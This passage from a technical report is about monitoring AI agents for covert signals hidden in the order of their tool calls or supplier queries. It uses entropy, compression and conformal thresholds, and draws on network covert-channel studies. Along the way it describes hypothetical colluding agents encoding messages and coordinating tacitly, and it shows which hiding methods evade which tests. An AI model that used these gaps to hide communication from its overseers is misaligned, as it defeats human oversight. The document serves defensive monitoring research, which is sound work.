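For the rotating buyer, the conditional entropy is zero. If the buyer starts choosing its first supplier according to an encrypted message, the conditional entropy rises to 2.32 bits, but the entropy of single orderings and their frequency table stay the same. This test helps only if the innocent agent's successive orderings depend on one another, because when they are independent, the conditional entropy equals the entropy of single orderings.

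In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2025) measured how much an AI agent's tool calls depended on the calls before them, in order to predict calls and save computation. The agent made 6,014 calls in 322 runs of simulated science experiments. The entropy of a call was 3.50 bits on its own, 2.52 bits given the previous call and 1.93 bits given the previous two. After moving to a new place, the agent looked around as its next action in 88.7% of cases.

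The bias from small samples grows with the length of the history. Jia and Li's statistical test for adding the second-to-last call has 3,914 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of additional probabilities to estimate. By the first-order formula, these would lower the estimate by about 3,914 ÷ (2 × 6,014 × 0.693) = 0.47 bits even if that call had no influence. The observed drop was 0.59 bits, so most of it could be due to bias. The formula is rough when many combinations are rare, but the first drop, from adding the last call, is much less doubtful because the estimated bias is only 0.04 of its 0.98 bits. Some of the remaining dependence presumably reflects what the tasks required. The agent could also repeat a tool, so these figures aren't estimates for orderings of distinct items.

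### Corrected conditional entropy in network traffic

In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) used conditional entropy to detect messages hidden in the delays between network packets. They sorted the delays into five bins, chosen so that ordinary traffic fell into each equally often, and examined patterns of m successive bin numbers. The plain conditional entropy, CE, is the entropy of patterns of length m minus that of patterns of length m − 1.

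As the patterns get longer, CE falls towards zero whether or not the traffic is regular. If a pattern of four delays occurs only once in the data, then the pattern of five that begins with it also occurs only once, and the fifth delay looks perfectly predictable. Gianvecchio and Wang therefore used a corrected version that earlier researchers had developed for heartbeats and other biological signals:

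CCE(m) = CE(m) + U(m) × H(1).

Here U(m) is the share of patterns of length m that occur only once, and H(1) is the entropy of single values. As m grows, CE falls and the correction rises. The estimate is the lowest CCE over the different lengths.

The same problem arises with orderings. If 20 successive lists are all different, every pair of neighbouring lists is also unique, so the plain conditional entropy is about zero. This would suggest that each list was predictable from the last, but the data contain no repetition on which to base a prediction. The correction adds 100% of the single-list entropy, so CCE is about 4.3 bits.

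Gianvecchio and Wang paired this test with a plain entropy test on single delays, using 65,536 narrow bins. An extended version of their study, *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, covers four ways of hiding messages and tests 100 samples of 2,000 delays for each. The figures are the shares of samples with hidden messages that each test flagged.

| Channel | What it does to the delays | Entropy test | CCE test |
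| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPCTC | Sends or withholds a packet in each time slot | 100% | 100% |
| TRCTC | Replays real delays in an order set by the message | 2% | 100% |
| MBCTC | Draws delays from a model fitted to real traffic | 55% | 95% |
| JitterBug | Adds up to 20 milliseconds to real delays | 100% | 4% |

The 2007 paper omits MBCTC but reports the same rates for the other three channels. The false-positive rate was 1% in every case except MBCTC, where the CCE test flagged no ordinary samples. With 100 ordinary samples, a rate of 1% is one false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

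TRCTC is the closest parallel to the rotating buyer. Its delays came from real traffic, so their overall distribution looked normal, but encoding the message broke the usual connection between one delay and the next. The average CCE rose from 1.96 bits for ordinary web traffic to 2.22, near the maximum of 2.32. MBCTC lowered the average to 1.16 because it refitted its model every 100 packets, which made short delays follow short delays more often than in real traffic. An upper threshold of 2.16 flagged TRCTC and a lower threshold of 1.50 flagged MBCTC, so a monitor with only one threshold would have missed one of the channels.

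JitterBug preserved most of the relationships between delays, and its changes were too small to move many delays from one of the five wide bins to another. The narrow bins revealed these changes. Each narrow bin was also equally likely to contain a delay from ordinary traffic, which gave that traffic nearly the highest possible entropy. JitterBug's delays filled the bins less evenly, so their entropy was lower.

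The two entropy tests did far better than the older methods in the same experiment. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected every IPCTC sample but at most 3% of the others. A test of whether the variance was unusually constant detected 54% of IPCTC samples and at most 4% of the others. Ordinary traffic varied so much on this measure that one odd stretch of packets could make a sample with a hidden message look normal.

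The entropy tests needed a lot of data, though. They easily detected IPCTC from 500 delays, but needed between 700 and 1,000 for TRCTC, at least 1,600 for JitterBug, and close to 2,000 for MBCTC. With 500 delays, the CCE test caught only 27% of MBCTC samples.

To use the method on orderings, a monitor would treat each list as one value in the series. A sample of 2,000 values would require 2,000 lists, or 10,000 queries from the five-supplier buyer. The monitor would also have to group the orderings, because 120 orderings make 14,400 possible pairs of successive lists. It could group them by Kendall distances of 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more, which would leave 16 pairs to count. These groups make up 27%, 33%, 22% and 18% of the innocent buyer's lists. But they have the same weakness as the five wide bins. The monitor would see no change if a signal replaced some orderings with others at the same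 distance, so it should also test the individual orderings.

### Compression as a test of regularity

Compression programs such as gzip shorten a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. The more repetition a log contains, the smaller the compressed file. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), which applies gzip to text, notes that such programs can adapt to recurring patterns without information about the process that produced them. The paper divides the compressed size by the original size, so a lower ratio means a more regular text.

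Wendzel used compression to detect messages hidden in the order of network packets, which makes this the closest of these network experiments to the monitor's problem. The method modifies a test that Cabuk and colleagues had devised for packet delays. It works as follows:

1. Record 201 packets from one flow and number them by their place in the original sequence.
2. Take the difference between each packet's number and the previous one. The order 35, 36, 38, 37 gives +1, +2 and −1.
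3. Write down each difference without its sign, followed by A if it is odd and B if it is even. The example becomes 1A2B1A.
4. Compress the resulting string with gzip and divide its original length by its compressed length.

Wendzel prints the last formula with the fraction inverted, but the reported scores follow the version here, in which a higher score means a more regular order. Packets in perfect sequence produce the string "1A" repeated 200 times. Gzip reduces these 400 characters to 27, for a score of 14.8. About 28% of the real flows had this score.

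To represent encrypted messages, Wendzel randomly reordered packets within groups of two, three or four. The resulting flows had average scores of 3.98, 2.62 and 2.26, respectively, compared with 10.67 for an initial set of 454 real flows. Wendzel then compared 720 flows of each type with 720 real flows, and measured false positives on 1,156 real flows. A decision-tree program later refined the hand-picked thresholds for groups of three and four.

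| Packets per group | Threshold | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.6 | 94.5% | 5.19% |
| 3, hand-picked | 3.0 | 99.2% | 1.04% |
| 3, refined | 2.89 | 99.5% | 0.61% |
| 4, hand-picked | 2.75 | 99.5% | 0.26% |
| 4, refined | 2.59 | 99.8% | 0.09% |

Wendzel considers the 5.19% rate for pairs impractical except where traffic is very light. The lowest rate, 0.09%, comes from one false alarm among the 1,156 flows, so the true rate could be nearly 0.5%.

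The best threshold also depends on group size, which a monitor won't know. At a threshold of 3.0, the test detected none of the flows with reordered pairs. For a mixture of all three group sizes, the best single threshold was 4.5, which gave an accuracy of 94.8% and a false-positive rate of 4.93%. The signals that could carry the most information per packet were the easiest to detect.

Ordinary packet delays vary a great deal. In Cabuk and colleagues' original test, hidden messages made the delays more repetitive, so high compression was suspicious. In Wendzel's version, high compression is a sign of normal traffic because ordinary packets mostly arrive in sequence.

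Wendzel's accuracy figures can't be carried over to agents, because real traffic arrives in sequence much more consistently than most agents follow their ordering habits. The innocent buyer uses alphabetical order in only 27% of its lists, so its log would already be fairly irregular. An ideal compressor would need 4.28 bits for each of the buyer's lists and 6.91 for each of a shuffler's, or 1.6 times as many. The gaps in Wendzel's data were larger: the average score for real traffic was 2.7 times the score for reordered pairs and 4.7 times the score for groups of four. If only 10% of the buyer's lists carried a signal, the ideal compressed log would be 11% longer than normal.

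The results also depend on how the monitor encodes the orderings. Wendzel's coding drops the signs of the differences between successive items, so it writes both A, B, C, D, E and E, D, C, B, A as 1A1A1A1A. That may do little harm with packets, which rarely arrive in reverse, but with an agent it could make two code orderings indistinguishable. The monitor could keep the signs or give each complete ordering its own symbol.

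A broader study of packet delays suggests that compression works better combined with other measurements than alone. In *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels*, Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby (2017) compared real internet traffic with ten kinds of hidden timing channel. The compression measure had a median of 1.00 for both real and covert flows, but it varied more among the real flows, and the study's feature-selection methods ranked it among the most useful measurements.

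A decision tree using all the measurements, including one kind of entropy, found 95% of the covert flows in the main test and wrongly flagged 0.14% of the real ones. In a further test that included two channels absent from training, it found 84% and wrongly flagged 0.21%. Part of this success may come from flow length, since the covert flows had a median of 1,774 packets, compared with 23 for the real ones, and packet count was another of the most useful measurements.

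### Compressing with the reference distribution

Gzip has to find patterns in the log itself, which is difficult when the log is short. A monitor with a reference distribution can skip the compression program and calculate how long each list would be in a code designed for the innocent agent. In the ideal code, an ordering with probability P takes log₂(1 ÷ P) bits, so common orderings get short codes. For the buyer with a dispersion of 0.3, alphabetical order takes 1.87 bits, the order C, A, D, B, E takes 7.08 bits, and reverse alphabetical order takes 19.24 bits.

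The average code length for an innocent buyer equals its entropy. For other buyers, the two can be very different.

| Buyer | Entropy | Average code length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent | 4.28 | 4.28 |
| Signals in 10% of lists, using all orderings equally | 4.77 | 4.91 |
| Signals in every list, using all orderings equally | 6.91 | 10.55 |
| Uses alphabetical and reverse order half the time each | 1.00 | 10.55 |
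| Always uses alphabetical order | 0.00 | 1.87 |
| Has reverse alphabetical as its habitual order | 4.28 | 16.83 |

The buyer with two code orderings has unusually low entropy but a very high average code length, because the reverse order is very rare in the reference distribution. The buyer whose habit has reversed has normal entropy and the highest code length. In each row, the code length minus the entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the buyer's orderings from the reference distribution.

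Under a Mallows model, a list's code length is 1.87 bits plus 1.74 bits for each reversed pair. Testing the average code length is then the same as testing the average Kendall distance, so the monitor again needs about 200 lists to detect a signal in 10% of them. With a different reference distribution, such as one calculated from the AI model's own token probabilities, the code length can also reflect habits that have no single central order. Errors in that distribution make the code length wrong too, particularly for rare orderings, where a probability ten times too low adds 3.3 bits each time the ordering occurs.

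## Why do harmless ordering habits cause false alarms?

Every test described so far detects departures from the reference distribution, but an agent can depart from it without sending a signal. Some false alarms happen by chance, because an innocent agent's lists will occasionally look unusual. Others happen because the agent's ordering really does differ from the reference, but for a harmless reason. In those cases the test has measured the ordering correctly, but it is wrong to conclude that the difference carries a message.

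For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security staff who watch company networks. The interviewees used the term "benign trigger" for an alarm that is correct but has a legitimate explanation, such as an alarm about an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. They attributed most of their tools' false positives to benign triggers.

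### An unusual but stable routine

Suppose a company runs hundreds of buyers, and the monitor pools their lists into one reference distribution, the alphabetical Mallows model with a dispersion of 0.3 from the earlier examples. One buyer serves a remote site and always queries the suppliers in order of delivery time: D, B, E, A, C. This list puts six of the ten pairs out of alphabetical order, so the buyer's average distance is 6, far above the threshold of 1.59 for a batch of 200 lists. The monitor will flag this buyer in every batch, even though its order is completely predictable.

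Much smaller differences can also trigger an alarm in a large enough batch. Suppose another buyer prefers alphabetical order like the rest but has a dispersion of 0.35. It reverses any given pair of neighbours in 26% of its lists, compared with 23% for a typical buyer, and its average distance is 1.65 instead of 1.39. A signal in about 7% of a typical buyer's lists would raise the average by the same amount. The table uses the normal approximation and sets each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%.

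| Lists in the batch | Threshold for average distance | Chance of flagging a typical buyer | Chance of flagging the slightly less regular buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.04 | 1% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.59 | 1% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 1.48 | 1% | nearly 100% |

Collecting more lists usually helps a monitor by reducing the effect of chance, but here it makes a false alarm more likely because the difference between the buyers is real.

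### Changes in the prompt, the tools or the model

Agents often follow the order of a list in their instructions, so changing the list can change their order. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), five models chose between two tools for placing an order. When the tools differed only in their own names or their servers' names, every model picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials, so swapping the two entries would have reversed the choice nearly every time. Position mattered less when a model strongly preferred one tool's design. In 97% of trials, GPT picked the tool that took its inputs as separate fields, and it picked the first-listed tool in only 51%.

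Rewording a tool's description can also change the effect of position. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two OpenAI models chose between two tools with identical descriptions, and the first-listed tool's share of the choices was 72 percentage points higher than the second's. One of the models strongly favoured the second position instead when the description praised a tool whose limit was too small for the request.

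These experiments recorded which single tool a model chose, but a buyer that chooses one supplier at a time could be just as sensitive to the order of its supplier list. An administrator who re-sorts that list by price could then change the order in which the buyer picks suppliers that same day. The buyer's ordering may also become less regular when a new manager writes vaguer requests, since Yagubyan found that the clarity of a task affected an agent's consistency more than the choice of model did.

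A model update can change these habits. For example, the fixed opening in Llama 3's coin flips disappeared in Llama 3.1. If a provider updates the model behind 1,000 buyers, all of them may depart from the reference distribution on the same day. That many alarms at once would suggest that the update was the cause, but they would also make it hard to notice one buyer that had started signalling that week.

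### Orders that the agent did not choose

Sometimes the software around an agent determines the order. Programs often store items in structures that don't keep them in a fixed order. In the programming language Python, for example, a set of supplier names can come out in a different order each time the program restarts, because Python randomises the internal numbers it uses to store text. A buyer that works through such a set might use one order for weeks and then switch to another after a routine restart. In Go, the order can change every time a program loops through a map, the language's standard lookup table. Go's designers did this on purpose so that programmers wouldn't rely on a fixed order. A database also guarantees no order unless the query specifies one, so the same query may return suppliers in a different order after maintenance.

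Parallel calls cause a different problem. If the buyer sends all five queries at once and the log records them as the replies arrive, the recorded order depends on how quickly the suppliers respond. Suppose response times follow an exponential distribution, a common model of random waiting times, and average one second for supplier A and two for supplier B. A's reply will then arrive before B's in two-thirds of cases. If A's server slows to an average of four seconds, A's reply will arrive first in only one-third. With all five suppliers, the logged orders follow a Plackett-Luce model in which each supplier's weight is inversely proportional to its average response time. Even if the monitor fits this model very well, the weights reflect the suppliers' response times rather than the buyer's habits, so a supplier's server upgrade could cause a false alarm.

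### How Chrome's order became random

The best-documented harmless change in ordering comes from web browsers. A browser starts an encrypted connection by sending a message called a ClientHello, which anyone on the network can read. The message lists the encryption methods the browser supports and optional features called extensions. TLS, the standard for these connections, allows the extensions to appear in any order, except that `pre_shared_key` must come last if it is present. Each program normally sent its extensions in the same order every time, so the order helped to identify the program.

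In 2017, researchers at the software company Salesforce introduced JA3, a method that turns the greeting's ordered lists into a short code, or fingerprint. Any change in the order produces a completely different fingerprint. Google's software was already inserting random dummy values into its greetings, so Salesforce designed JA3 to ignore them and keep a single fingerprint for each program. But JA3 kept the order of everything else. The method was useful against malware. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) notes that one JA3 fingerprint matched many samples of a program called Dyre, and that such a match can hold even when the internet address changes.

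It also caused false alarms for customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Bocharov and Martinetti write in *Advancing Threat Intelligence* that some customers blocked traffic with an unfamiliar JA3 fingerprint, then found that it came from a new browser release or a phone with an updated operating system.

Benjamin (2021), in *Add an option to permute ClientHello extension order*, changed Google's encryption library so that it could choose a new extension order for each connection. Adrian (2022), in *Intent to Ship*, then announced the switch to random order in Chrome. Adrian was concerned that servers and network equipment would come to depend on Chrome's fixed order and then fail when Google changed the browser. Shuffling the extensions would prevent this, though Adrian warned that it might cause problems for "network monitoring software".

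Foote, Kumar and Woodson report in *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation* that the effect was visible across the network of Fastly, which delivers web pages for other sites. The share of Chrome connections with the browser's usual fingerprint began to fall sharply there on 20 January 2023. They put the number of possible extension orders at nearly 15 factorial, or about 1.3 trillion. The entropy of Chrome's extension order had therefore risen from roughly zero to about 40 bits per greeting, close to the maximum that the TLS rules allow.

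In any one copy of Chrome, the order became random as soon as the feature was switched on. A test for unusually high entropy would have flagged that copy within a few connections, and so would a compression test. Both would have correctly detected the randomness, but Chrome was sending no hidden message.

Peakhour, another web security company, afterwards counted 156,405 different fingerprints from one group of desktop Chrome 109 browsers. When Peakhour sorted the extensions before calculating the fingerprints, the whole group produced just one. Bocharov and Martinetti call the older fingerprints "almost useless" for identifying the latest version of Chrome. The replacement, JA4, appeared in September 2023 and sorts the extensions, so shuffling no longer affects the result.

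However, sorting discards the original order, which Cassar, a co-founder of Peakhour, says might help to distinguish Chrome from a program that imitates it. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show whether it does. Cassar argues that a large number of fingerprints before sorting isn't evidence either way, since a popular browser that shuffles its extensions should produce many. According to Peakhour, David McGrew of the network company Cisco also warned that allowing extensions in any order could create a "subliminal channel" for tracking people or transmitting information. A fingerprint based on sorted extensions could not reveal this channel, because the signal would be in the order.

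Chrome's change also reversed what counted as suspicious. Peakhour suggests that shuffled extensions may now be a sign of the real Chrome, so a program that claims to be a recent version but always uses the same order should be checked. Yet *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, published three years after the change, still lists "odd extension orders" among the signs of automated or malicious programs. A monitor that relied on this sign without allowing for Chrome's shuffling would be using an outdated reference distribution.

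Other programs followed Chrome. Catanzaro (2023), in *ClientHello extension permutation*, noted that Firefox's encryption library had also begun to shuffle its extensions and asked the developers of another library, GnuTLS, to do the same. They did, but their first version reshuffled the extensions whenever a server requested a second greeting. Under the TLS standard, the second greeting should match the first, with limited exceptions. A change note from GnuTLS (2025) describes failed connections to a server that checked this strictly. The developers fixed the problem by shuffling only the first greeting. The server had correctly detected a breach of the standard, but a bug in a privacy feature had caused it.

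### Matching orders without communication

Ordering habits can also cause false alarms when a monitor treats matching lists as a possible sign of coordination, because two agents built on the same model share its habits. Suppose two typical buyers, each with a dispersion of 0.3, work independently. The probability that they produce the same list is the sum of the squared probabilities of all 120 orderings, which is 10.9%. If every ordering were equally likely, it would be 1 in 120, or 0.8%. Over 200 rounds, the two buyers should match about 22 times. A monitor that assumed all orderings were equally likely would expect fewer than two matches, so it would raise a false alarm.

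A shared prompt can make the orderings match even more often. If both buyers follow the same supplier list, shuffled daily, their orderings will match every time, and the monitor might wrongly flag the matches as a secret code.

Programs that share software show the same effect in the messages they send to open a connection. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) explains that a program written in Go will probably share a fingerprint with other Go programs, because they use the same library. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), three tools that let software or AI agents operate a browser, including one from Claude, produced the same three JA4 fingerprints as ordinary Chrome. All of them used Chrome 144.

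Different models don't necessarily behave independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Agents may also match on purpose without exchanging a message. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses focal points, which are choices that stand out enough for people to settle on them independently. Two buyers that each want to match the other might both choose alphabetical order because it stands out.

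To judge whether a match is suspicious, the monitor needs an estimate of how often independent agents would match on the same task. A dispute about the similarity of AI-written text shows why this baseline matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected answers from 42 models to 30 questions, each in several wordings. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, answers averaged 0.821 for the same wording and 0.781 across different wordings. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that even answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored 0.70 to 0.72, because they addressed the same question in the same language and style. For orderings, the corresponding baseline in the example above is 10.9% rather than 0.8%.

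### How many alarms are real

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if signalling is rare. Suppose a monitor tests 10,000 agents, one of which is signalling. Its test has a power of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5.19%, the rate of Wendzel's compression test for reordered pairs of packets. On average, the test will flag 0.95 signalling agents and 9,999 × 0.0519 = 519 innocent ones, so about one alarm in 550 is real. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

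share of alarms that are real = (p × power) ÷ [p × power + (1 − p) × false-positive rate],

where p is the share of agents that are signalling.

| False-positive rate | Innocent agents flagged | Real alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.19% | 519 | about 1 in 550 |
| 1% | 100 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 1 in 2 |

Improving the test's power hardly helps. At a false-positive rate of 5.19%, only one in 520 alarms would be real even if the test caught every signal.

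Axelsson (1999) brought this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and conclude that the chance is 99%.

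Axelsson considered a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. If it had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, 20 of the million records would be suspicious. Even if the detector caught all 20, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms. The numbers of records and intrusions are rough assumptions, but the same calculation works with other numbers.

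Harmless changes to an agent's prompt or routine can cause more false alarms than chance does. Suppose the monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.1% in control episodes that all use the same prompt, tools and model. Suppose also that in real use, 1% of innocent agents have recently had a change of prompt or routine, and the test flags every one of them. The monitor will then flag about 110 innocent agents instead of ten, and only one alarm in 117 will be real instead of one in 12. A stricter threshold might remove the ten chance alarms, but it would remove few of the other 100 if those agents' orderings had changed a lot.

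Records from a working security team show a similar imbalance. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examined 115.6 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre from 2018 to 2022. About 0.01% were linked to successful attacks. Harmless activity set off 49%, and failed attacks set off at least another 27%. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so these shares may not apply elsewhere. There were also fewer separate incidents than alerts, since one compromised server set off more than 1,000 alerts. The network alerts could not detect four of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

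## How should the alarm threshold be set for agents that differ and change?

Agents with different harmless habits need different thresholds. A monitor can set them from one pooled reference distribution, from a separate reference for each agent, or from a hierarchical model, which estimates an agent's habits from both its own lists and those of other agents.

### One reference for all agents, or one for each

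Suppose a company's innocent buyers differ in their average distance from alphabetical order. These averages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The monitor tests batches of 200 lists, and its threshold is meant to flag 1% of innocent batches.

With a pooled reference, the threshold must allow for the differences between buyers, so it rises from 1.59 to 2.01. The false alarms then come from a few buyers. An innocent buyer with an average of 2.0 would trigger an alarm in nearly half of its batches, while a typical buyer almost never would. The pooled threshold is also too lenient for very regular buyers. A buyer that normally averages 1.0 would have to signal in about a quarter of its lists to raise its average to 2.0.

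Comparing each buyer with its own past removes these differences, but the monitor may have few past lists. With 20 control lists, the estimate of a buyer's average is so uncertain that the threshold has to be 0.68 above it, while a signal in 10% of lists raises the average by only 0.36.

A hierarchical model takes a weighted average of the buyer's own figure and the fleet's. In this example, the buyer's own figure gets a weight of n ÷ (n + 25), where n is the number of control lists and 25 is the variance among one buyer's lists (1.56) divided by the variance between buyers (0.25²). If a new buyer averages 1.90 over 20 lists, its own figure gets a weight of 44%, and the estimate is 1.62.

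The table shows the power to detect a signal in 10% of lists, under the normal approximation.

| Control lists from this buyer | Pooled reference | Own reference | Hierarchical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16% | 15% | 28% |
| 200 | 16% | 68% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 16% | 88% | 88% |

The hierarchical model helps most when an agent is new, but it can set the threshold too low for an unusual agent. The remote-site buyer's lists all have a distance of 6. After 20 lists, the model would estimate the buyer's distance at 3.44 and set the threshold at 3.92, so every list would still trigger an alarm.

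Grouping the agents can fix this. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) sorts people into groups, each with its own central ranking and spread. *Rank-based Bayesian clustering via covariate-informed Mallows mixtures* (Eliseussen, Frigessi and Vitelli, 2023) also uses what is known about each person to form the groups. A monitor could use a buyer's site and model version in the same way, so a new buyer at a remote site would start with the reference for remote sites.

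### Conditioning on the task and the prompt

One agent may also need different baselines for different kinds of work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of computer security logs, used a separate baseline of normal volume for each account, database table and hour of the day. These baselines found 29 of 39 data thefts without adding false alarms. A baseline that did not vary by hour raised alarms about nightly backups instead.

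A monitor that checks orderings can treat routine and urgent orders separately, and do the same for different prompt templates. But five kinds of order, four templates and two model versions make 40 combinations, and few agents produce enough control lists for all of them.

The alternative is to build the task and prompt into the score. For each list, the monitor calculates the code length given the prompt, so an agent that follows the prompt's order gets a low score whatever that order is. It then subtracts the average code length for that task and divides by the standard deviation. Without this step, tasks that give the agent more freedom over order would look more suspicious because their orderings are less predictable. The adjusted scores from different tasks can share one threshold if their distributions have similar shapes. The monitor should check this in the control episodes, particularly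 among the highest scores.

### Conformal calibration

The thresholds above rely on a normal approximation. Conformal calibration avoids this by using the ranks of the control scores:

1. Divide the signal-free episodes into two sets. Use the first to build the reference distribution and keep the second as control episodes.
2. Choose a score that is higher for more unusual episodes, such as the average code length of the lists, and don't change it afterwards.
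3. Score all n control episodes and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For a false-positive rate of α, take the score at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Flag a new episode if its score exceeds the threshold.

An innocent new episode of the same kind as the n control episodes is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 controls, it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest, so a monitor that flags only episodes scoring above every control has a false-positive rate of 1%. With 50 controls, the same rule has a rate of 1 in 51, or about 2%, and no stricter rule is possible. A rate of 1% therefore needs at least 99 controls, and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. If each episode is a batch of 20 lists, 99 controls require 1,980 lists.

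Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, express the same rule as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of control scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (n + 1).

The monitor flags the episode if p is at most α.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of controls the monitor might have collected. A monitor that happens to collect unusually regular controls will set its threshold too low and keep getting too many false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the true false-positive rate across sets of controls. With 99 controls and a target of 1%, the true rate has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 2%. With 999 controls, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

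A monitor needs more controls to give 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the target false-alarm rate, α. The minimum is log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − α), rounded up.

| Target false-positive rate | Controls to meet it on average | Controls for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, ran into this limit with monitors that read an AI agent's internal activity. One test set had only 23 independent control cases, too few even for a 10% rate, so Gao set no threshold for it.

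Tied scores can also leave a monitor without a usable threshold. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which gives early warning that an agent's task is failing, 25 of 48 experimental runs never raised an alarm. Their scores had only a few possible values, and successful control episodes reached the highest value too often for the monitor to flag that value. The Kendall distance of one five-item list has the same problem because it has only 11 possible values. About 2% of the innocent buyer's lists have a distance of 5 or more, and 0.5% have a distance of 6 or more, so no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. Averaging the distance over a batch of lists allows more possible values.

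Calibrating all tasks together limits only their combined false-positive rate, so one task could have a rate of 5% while others have rates near zero. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) describes a version that ranks scores only within the same group, which guarantees the rate for every group but requires enough controls in each. When a group has too few, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines its first observations with data from other groups. That method assumes the groups are exchangeable, meaning the new group could just as well have been any of the others. It predicts outcomes such as survey answers, so a monitor would have to adapt it to anomaly scores.

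### When new episodes differ from the controls

Conformal calibration doesn't protect against a change in the kind of episode. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that use tool-call records to find agents under an attacker's control. They set each threshold on training data to catch 80% of attacks. One detector flagged 12% to 32% of harmless runs in familiar domains, and 50% to 72% when the domain and all its tools were new.

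They then reset the thresholds using 200 unlabelled runs from each new domain, aiming for the original alarm rate. This reduced the detector's average false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%. But another detector, recalibrated the same way, caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when attacks made up 2% of the runs.

A smaller shift can also raise the false-alarm rate. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on a standard test of hijacked agents, but the rates on new cases were 18.7% and 20.0% for two kinds of monitor.

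Thresholds sometimes carry over. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot control, successful runs had similar scores on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the old thresholds would still work. None of these studies measured orderings, so anyone monitoring orderings has to test their own threshold, for example by running 100 new signal-free episodes after any change to the agent. If the true false-positive rate is still 1%, the chance of four or more alarms is less than 2%.

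If the mix of tasks has changed, the monitor can reweight its controls. Suppose 10% of the controls were urgent orders and the rest were routine, but urgent orders now make up half of the work. Each urgent control gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each routine control gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this works only if normal behaviour within each kind of task is unchanged, and that no weighting can make up for a kind of task missing from the controls.

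### Ghanem's combined detector

Ghanem proposes conformal calibration for a detector that combines five kinds of evidence:

- **Tool calls:** the entropy of an agent's call sequences and of the details it fills in.
- **Identity shuffling:** whether outcomes depend on which agent did what.
- **Mutual information:** how much an agent's output reveals about an outcome, such as who wins an auction, across many runs.
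- **Wording:** how far the agents' text departs from a model of innocent text.
- **Timing:** the intervals between messages and the rate of actions.

The identity-shuffling test is a permutation test that reassigns the agents' identities at random. It measures how many standard deviations the statistic for the true pairing of agents and outcomes lies from the average across shuffles.

A classifier combines all five kinds of evidence into one score. It learns from labelled examples with and without collusion, and the design includes testing it on ways of hiding messages that it didn't see in training. Ghanem's results are placeholder numbers, so the value of combining the evidence is still unknown.

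The combination could be useful for order signals because entropy doesn't measure what happens after a list. If the first supplier in a buyer's list reliably predicted which company won the next auction, the entropy of the buyer's orderings could be normal while the mutual information was high. However, the shuffling test assumes that innocent agents are interchangeable. The remote-site buyer has its own query order and may win different auctions because of its location, so the test could flag an ordinary difference as coordination. The monitor should shuffle identities only among similar agents and use control episodes with the same mix of agents.

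### Testing many agents and statistics

A single combined score needs only one threshold. If the monitor instead applies five separate tests to each of 200 innocent agents, a false-positive rate of 1% per test would produce an average of ten false alarms across the 1,000 tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 tests at or below 1%, each test must use a rate of 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. A conformal p-value can be that low only if there are at least 99,999 control episodes.

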